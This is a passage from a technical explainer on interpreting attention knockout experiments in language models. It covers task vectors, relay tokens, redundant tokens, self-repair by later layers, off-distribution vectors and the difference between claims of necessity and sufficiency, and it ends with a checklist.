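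The advantage of the separate vectors was small in some of the other tasks and disappeared in one. When the model had to tell digits below 5 from the rest, the answer vectors gave 60% accuracy, while a task vector averaged over many prompts gave 62%. Normal accuracy was only 64%, so this task can't distinguish the two methods well.

Bakalova and colleagues' results for Gemma fit this distinction. On tasks such as capitals, they replaced the information the last position receives from the answers with information from other valid pairs, and the model still performed the task. When they used random pairs, it mostly failed. The last position needed the relationship between the words, but not the particular countries and cities. But in two-class labelling, each label token has to keep its own class and label together, or the readers would have nothing to match.

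Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a mathematical reason why one vector can be too little. They propose that a task vector acts like a single demonstration, made by adding up the real ones with different weights. In a simplified transformer without a softmax, let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the input and answer of demonstration $i$, and $\beta_i$ its weight. The prediction for a new input $x$ is then proportional to

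$$\hat{y} = \Big(\sum_i \beta_i y_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big)^{\top} x$$

The last two factors multiply to a single number, so every prediction is a multiple of the same vector. A new input can change only the size or sign of the prediction, which puts the possible answers in one order or the reverse, so at most two different answers can come first. Dong and colleagues confirmed that task vectors fail in real language models on mappings that this kind of predictor can't represent. They also confirmed that inserting several vectors into a prompt with demonstrations improves performance.

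The limit applies to mappings that the model has to learn from the prompt. A task vector for capitals can lead to many different answers because the model already learned the capitals in training, and the vector only has to indicate which stored relation to use. The limit also doesn't explain the failure on string length, since that task has only two answers and one weighted sum could in principle separate them. That failure may occur because a vector extracted from one prompt doesn't place the boundary precisely enough, or because the model normally compares each new string with the stored examples directly.

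## When does a blocking experiment mislead?

A flat line in a knockout plot can mean that the blocked edges don't matter, but it can also appear because the information had already moved to other tokens, another token supplied the same information, or later layers made up for the loss. A steep drop can also mislead if the block produces internal vectors unlike any that occur in normal use.

### Information that has already moved

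If blocking attention from "by" to "Beats Music" in a window of layers leaves the probability of "Apple" unchanged, information about the subject may have reached "by" directly in an earlier layer, or indirectly through "owned". Widening the window to include that earlier layer blocks the first route but not the second. We can call an intermediate token like "owned" a relay.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, which studies how Gemma 3 27B rates its own answers. The prompt contains a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, and then instructions to rate how likely that answer is to be right. The model gives its rating after a final colon. Other experiments had shown that the line break right after the answer already holds a confidence signal, so the colon should get the signal from there.

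Yet blocking the edge from the line break to the colon had no effect. The instructions put more than a hundred tokens between the two, and any of them could have relayed the information. The researchers then tried a much shorter prompt that asks only for a digit from 0 to 9. There, the same block changed the rating in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% when they blocked the token after the line break as a control.

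Stopping every later token from reading the line break also revealed the effect in the long prompt, changing the rating in 20% of cases. This removes more than a hundred edges per layer instead of one. A more precise variant blocks everything and then reopens a single route. The rating changed in 50% of cases when no later token could read the last token of the answer, and in 20% when only the line break could read it. For the whole answer, the figures were 70% and 40%, so the line break is an important relay but not the only one.

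Relays also weaken one of the paper's conclusions. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, with either prompt. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't compute its confidence at the colon, but the tokens in between could have passed information about the question and answer to the colon. The short prompt makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, and Kumaran and colleagues advise caution about null results in their methods section.

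Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, are explicit that their knockout measures only the direct read. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, yes/no questions about images, and blocked attention from the final token in all 36 layers. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Blocked tokens | Question before image | Question after image |
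|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| Image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| Random text of the same size | +0.4 | −0.8 |

When the question came after the image, blocking the final token's attention to the question lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 53.2%. The loss is only partial because punctuation and an instruction to answer yes or no come after the question, and these tokens can still attend to it and pass its information to the final token.

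The same column contains an even clearer case, in which blocking the image did not hurt performance even though the questions are about the image. The question tokens come after the image, so they can pass on the image information needed to answer.

Relays may also explain part of the other column. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that when the question comes first, the final token computes its answer from the image and hardly uses the question. But they show that the image tokens absorb information about a question placed before them. Blocking the image therefore removes some information about the question too, so we can't tell how much of the 9.6 points comes from losing each.

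When they blocked the relays as well, the loss from blocking the image in this order grew to 20.4 points. They note that this broader block behaves less cleanly and treat it only as supporting evidence. As Geva and colleagues point out, a larger block makes the model less able to combine the parts of its input at all, so some of the extra damage is unrelated to the route under study. Shortening the prompt avoids this problem, but it changes the task, and the model may use a different route for the longer prompt.

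Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information may have leaked across before the blocked layers. They reply that they aimed to find critical edges, and that an edge is critical if removing it harms the prediction, even if some information leaked. This justifies treating a drop as evidence of a route, provided the drop isn't a side effect of the masking. It doesn't justify ruling out a route because the curve is flat, or using the size of a drop to measure how much the prediction depends on the blocked tokens.

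### Two tokens with the same information

A second token can hide the importance of a blocked one even without a relay. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.5 and 0.4, and both have the same value vector $v$. A third token has a weight of 0.1 and a value of zero. The head's output is $0.9v$, and the first token supplies 56% of it. Masking before the softmax has these effects:

| Blocked token | Remaining weights | Output | Fall |
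|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | $0.9v$ | – |
| First | 0.8, 0.2 | $0.8v$ | 11% |
| Second | 0.83, 0.17 | $0.83v$ | 7% |
| First and second | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Blocking the first token lowers the output by only 11%, because most of its attention moves to the second token, which provides the same thing. The drops from blocking each token separately add up to 19%, but blocking both at once removes the whole output. Zeroing the first token's weight after the softmax would lower the output by the full 56%, since it doesn't redistribute attention, but it has the side effects described earlier.

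Attention self-repair can make a blocking experiment mislead, and it also distorts gradients. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* compares it to a firing squad. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would kill him, stopping one soldier at a time suggests that neither is responsible.

The paper searched for real cases among the 1% of attention weights with the largest estimated effect on the output. It counted a case when at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal effects per unit of attention. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest attention scores together had a consistently larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately.

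This shows that the effect occurs in real models, but not how often it would make a knockout experiment misleading. The researchers selected the cases for the property that should produce the gap. A long input also has so many attention weights that even 1,200 cases could be a small share of them.

To correct gradient methods, the paper proposes recalculating the softmax at a higher temperature when computing gradients, which evens out the weights. At the paper's temperature of 2, the weights in our example become 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. The third token now counts for more, so the estimate depends more on the contrast between tokens that contain $v$ and one that doesn't.

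Combined with two other corrections, the temperature change gave a method that averaged 2.13 on a benchmark for finding a model's important connections, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method that has results for every task. But in a related test that removed one correction at a time, removing the temperature change usually did less harm than removing either of the others. The benchmark result is therefore weak evidence about how much attention self-repair matters.

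When several tokens may contain the same information, the direct remedy is to block them both separately and together. In a sentiment prompt, blocking one "Positive" label tests whether the model needs that particular label, while blocking all of them tests whether it needs any "Positive" label.

### Later layers that make up for the loss

Even if a block removes information from a head's output, later parts of the network may reduce the effect on the prediction. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models by replacing the outputs of single attention heads with outputs from unrelated text.

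A head's direct effect (DE) is what its output adds by itself to the score of the correct next token. If nothing later in the network responds to the replacement, the token's final score should change by as much as the direct effect does. Any difference is self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{score} - \Delta\,\text{DE}$$

For example, if removing a head's direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, or 60% of the removed effect.

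Averaged over as many as a million tokens of ordinary text, many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, and for the same head, later components compensated for most of the loss on one token and hardly any on another. Sometimes they overcompensated, so the model predicted the correct token better without the head. We therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every drop by a constant such as 1.5.

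Part of the effect comes from simple arithmetic. Before the output layer, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a helpful head usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ is the divisor before the change and $S'$ the divisor after it, then

$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\,\text{DE}$$

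Suppose the correct token has a score of 15 and the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, and they present it as a rough indication.

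Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3. That is the head's net contribution, so it misleads only if we take it as a measure of what the head writes. In Llama 7B, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

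These experiments replaced whole heads, so the percentages don't apply directly to attention knockout. But blocking an edge also changes head outputs, and the same neurons and normalisation steps can respond. Blocking a window of layers may reduce the problem, because some of the heads that could compensate are in the window and also lose the edge.

An experimenter can also hold the divisor fixed, or keep later components at their original values, as Gao and Gao did to measure what passes through their reader heads. Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair does limited harm when the aim is only to find the important parts of a network, because some parts matter so much more than others that their effects stand out even when partly hidden. Parts of borderline importance are more likely to be misclassified.

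### Vectors the model never meets in normal use

A model has never had to work with a blocked edge during training. As Rushing and Nanda point out, an intervention may create internal vectors that no input could produce, and the model's response to them can be erratic. A drop then shows that the model can't cope with the block, not necessarily that it needed the missing information. Researchers have tried to limit this problem in different ways:

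| Intervention | What the reading position gets instead | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Masking chosen tokens | More from every other token | Strong rescaling if the blocked tokens had much attention |
| Substituting vectors from another prompt | Realistic vectors with different content | The new content may affect the answer |
| Leaving only the first and current tokens visible | Mostly what the attention sink provides | Removes all other sources at once |

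Substitution disturbs the vectors less than deletion does. Rushing and Nanda compared the two for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head helped most. Setting the head's output to zero shortened the final vector in every case, while substituting an output from other text shortened it in about 91% of cases. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's score, although the head had been helping. Only normalisation could have caused this, because no later attention or MLP sublayer receives the head's output.

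In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the third approach. They gave models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and let the last position attend only to itself and the first token. They argue that this resembles what a head does when it has nothing to contribute. In six models, the last position already gave these two tokens between 64% and 80% of its attention on average.

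However, the average hides large differences between heads. If a head already gives the two tokens 80% of its attention, the block increases their weights by a factor of 1.25. If a head gives them only 5%, it increases them by a factor of 20. The block probably changes outputs most in the heads that contribute most to the prediction on a given prompt, so those heads may produce the least natural outputs.

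Zhou and colleagues also tried substitution, replacing the attention output at the last position with the output from the same prompt without "not". If the answer then changes from a non-amphibian to "frog", the model may have lost information about "not", or the new vector may have promoted "frog". Leaving only the first and current tokens visible avoids this ambiguity because it adds nothing from another prompt. Both methods pointed to attention in the middle layers, around layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Because the methods have different side effects, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

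The same block sometimes improved the answers. Blocking from a suitable layer to the end of the network raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. The test compares two possible answers, so disruption alone would be expected to push accuracy towards 50%. The late attention heads must therefore have been pushing the prediction towards the wrong answer. The 67.8% figure is the best result over all starting layers, so the gain is somewhat inflated.

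One could also measure how unusual the altered vectors are. Kumaran and colleagues did this for three interventions that change vectors directly, but not for blocking. The altered vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. However, this measure hardly distinguishes one question from another, because vectors from different questions were typically at least 0.997 similar to each other. With their stronger steering, which adds a confidence direction to the vector, the similarity to the originals fell slightly below the range for different questions.

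The control position is more convincing. The same interventions disturbed the token after the line break about as much but had almost no effect on the rating. If a general disturbance were responsible, intervening at either token would probably have affected the rating.

### Necessary, sufficient, or carrying particular content

Even a sound blocking result supports only one kind of claim. Researchers often want to make three, and each needs its own experiment:

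| Claim | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The edge is necessary | Block it and leave the others open | The prediction gets worse |
| A set of edges is sufficient | Disable all the others | The prediction survives |
| The edge carries particular content | Replace what it delivers with a version that differs in that content | The answer changes to match |

Bakalova and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2 are the clearest test of whether edges are sufficient. Kumaran and colleagues asked versions of all three questions about the vector at a single token, the line break after the answer.

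Researchers tested whether the vector at the line break was necessary by replacing it with an average over prompts with high and low confidence, which partly disrupted the rating. To test whether it was sufficient, they replaced the answer tokens with averages and then restored only the line break's original vector, in one layer. At layer 25, this recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered nothing. The line break is therefore partly sufficient, which is about all one can expect while everything else remains damaged.

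Restoring a vector can recover a prediction even when that vector isn't necessary for it. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, restoring the vector at the line break again recovered much of the lost confidence, but replacing it with an average did no more harm than the control. The written reasoning also contained information about confidence, especially near its end, so the final colon probably had another source for the rating. Conversely, blocking attention to the first position can damage a prediction even when the word there is irrelevant.

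To test what the line-break vectors carry, Kumaran and colleagues swapped them between prompts. A vector from a low-confidence prompt lowered the rating in a high-confidence one, and the opposite swap raised it. Swaps between prompts with similar confidence controlled for the effect of inserting a vector from a different question. The difference shows that the vector carries something that determines the rating. That may be confidence itself or something closely related, such as how obscure the topic is, because they matched the prompts for length but not for subject.

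Finding information in a vector isn't enough to establish any of the three claims. A simple statistical model could also predict the rating from the token after the line break, yet changing that token had almost no effect.

### Checklist for reading a knockout plot

- **Reading positions.** If the block applies only to the last position, relays remain open, and a flat curve doesn't exclude the blocked tokens as a source.
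- **First token.** If the block includes it, part of the drop may come from rescaled attention.
- **Window.** Check how many layers each point covers and whether its label gives the first layer or the centre.
- **Control.** The best control blocks edges that normally receive a similar amount of attention.
- **Redundancy.** If several tokens could supply the same information, look for a test that blocks them together.
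- **Vertical axis.** Check whether it shows probability, accuracy or agreement with the unblocked model.
- **Conclusion.** A drop supports a claim that the model needs the edges. A claim about what they carry, or about whether they are enough, needs another experiment.
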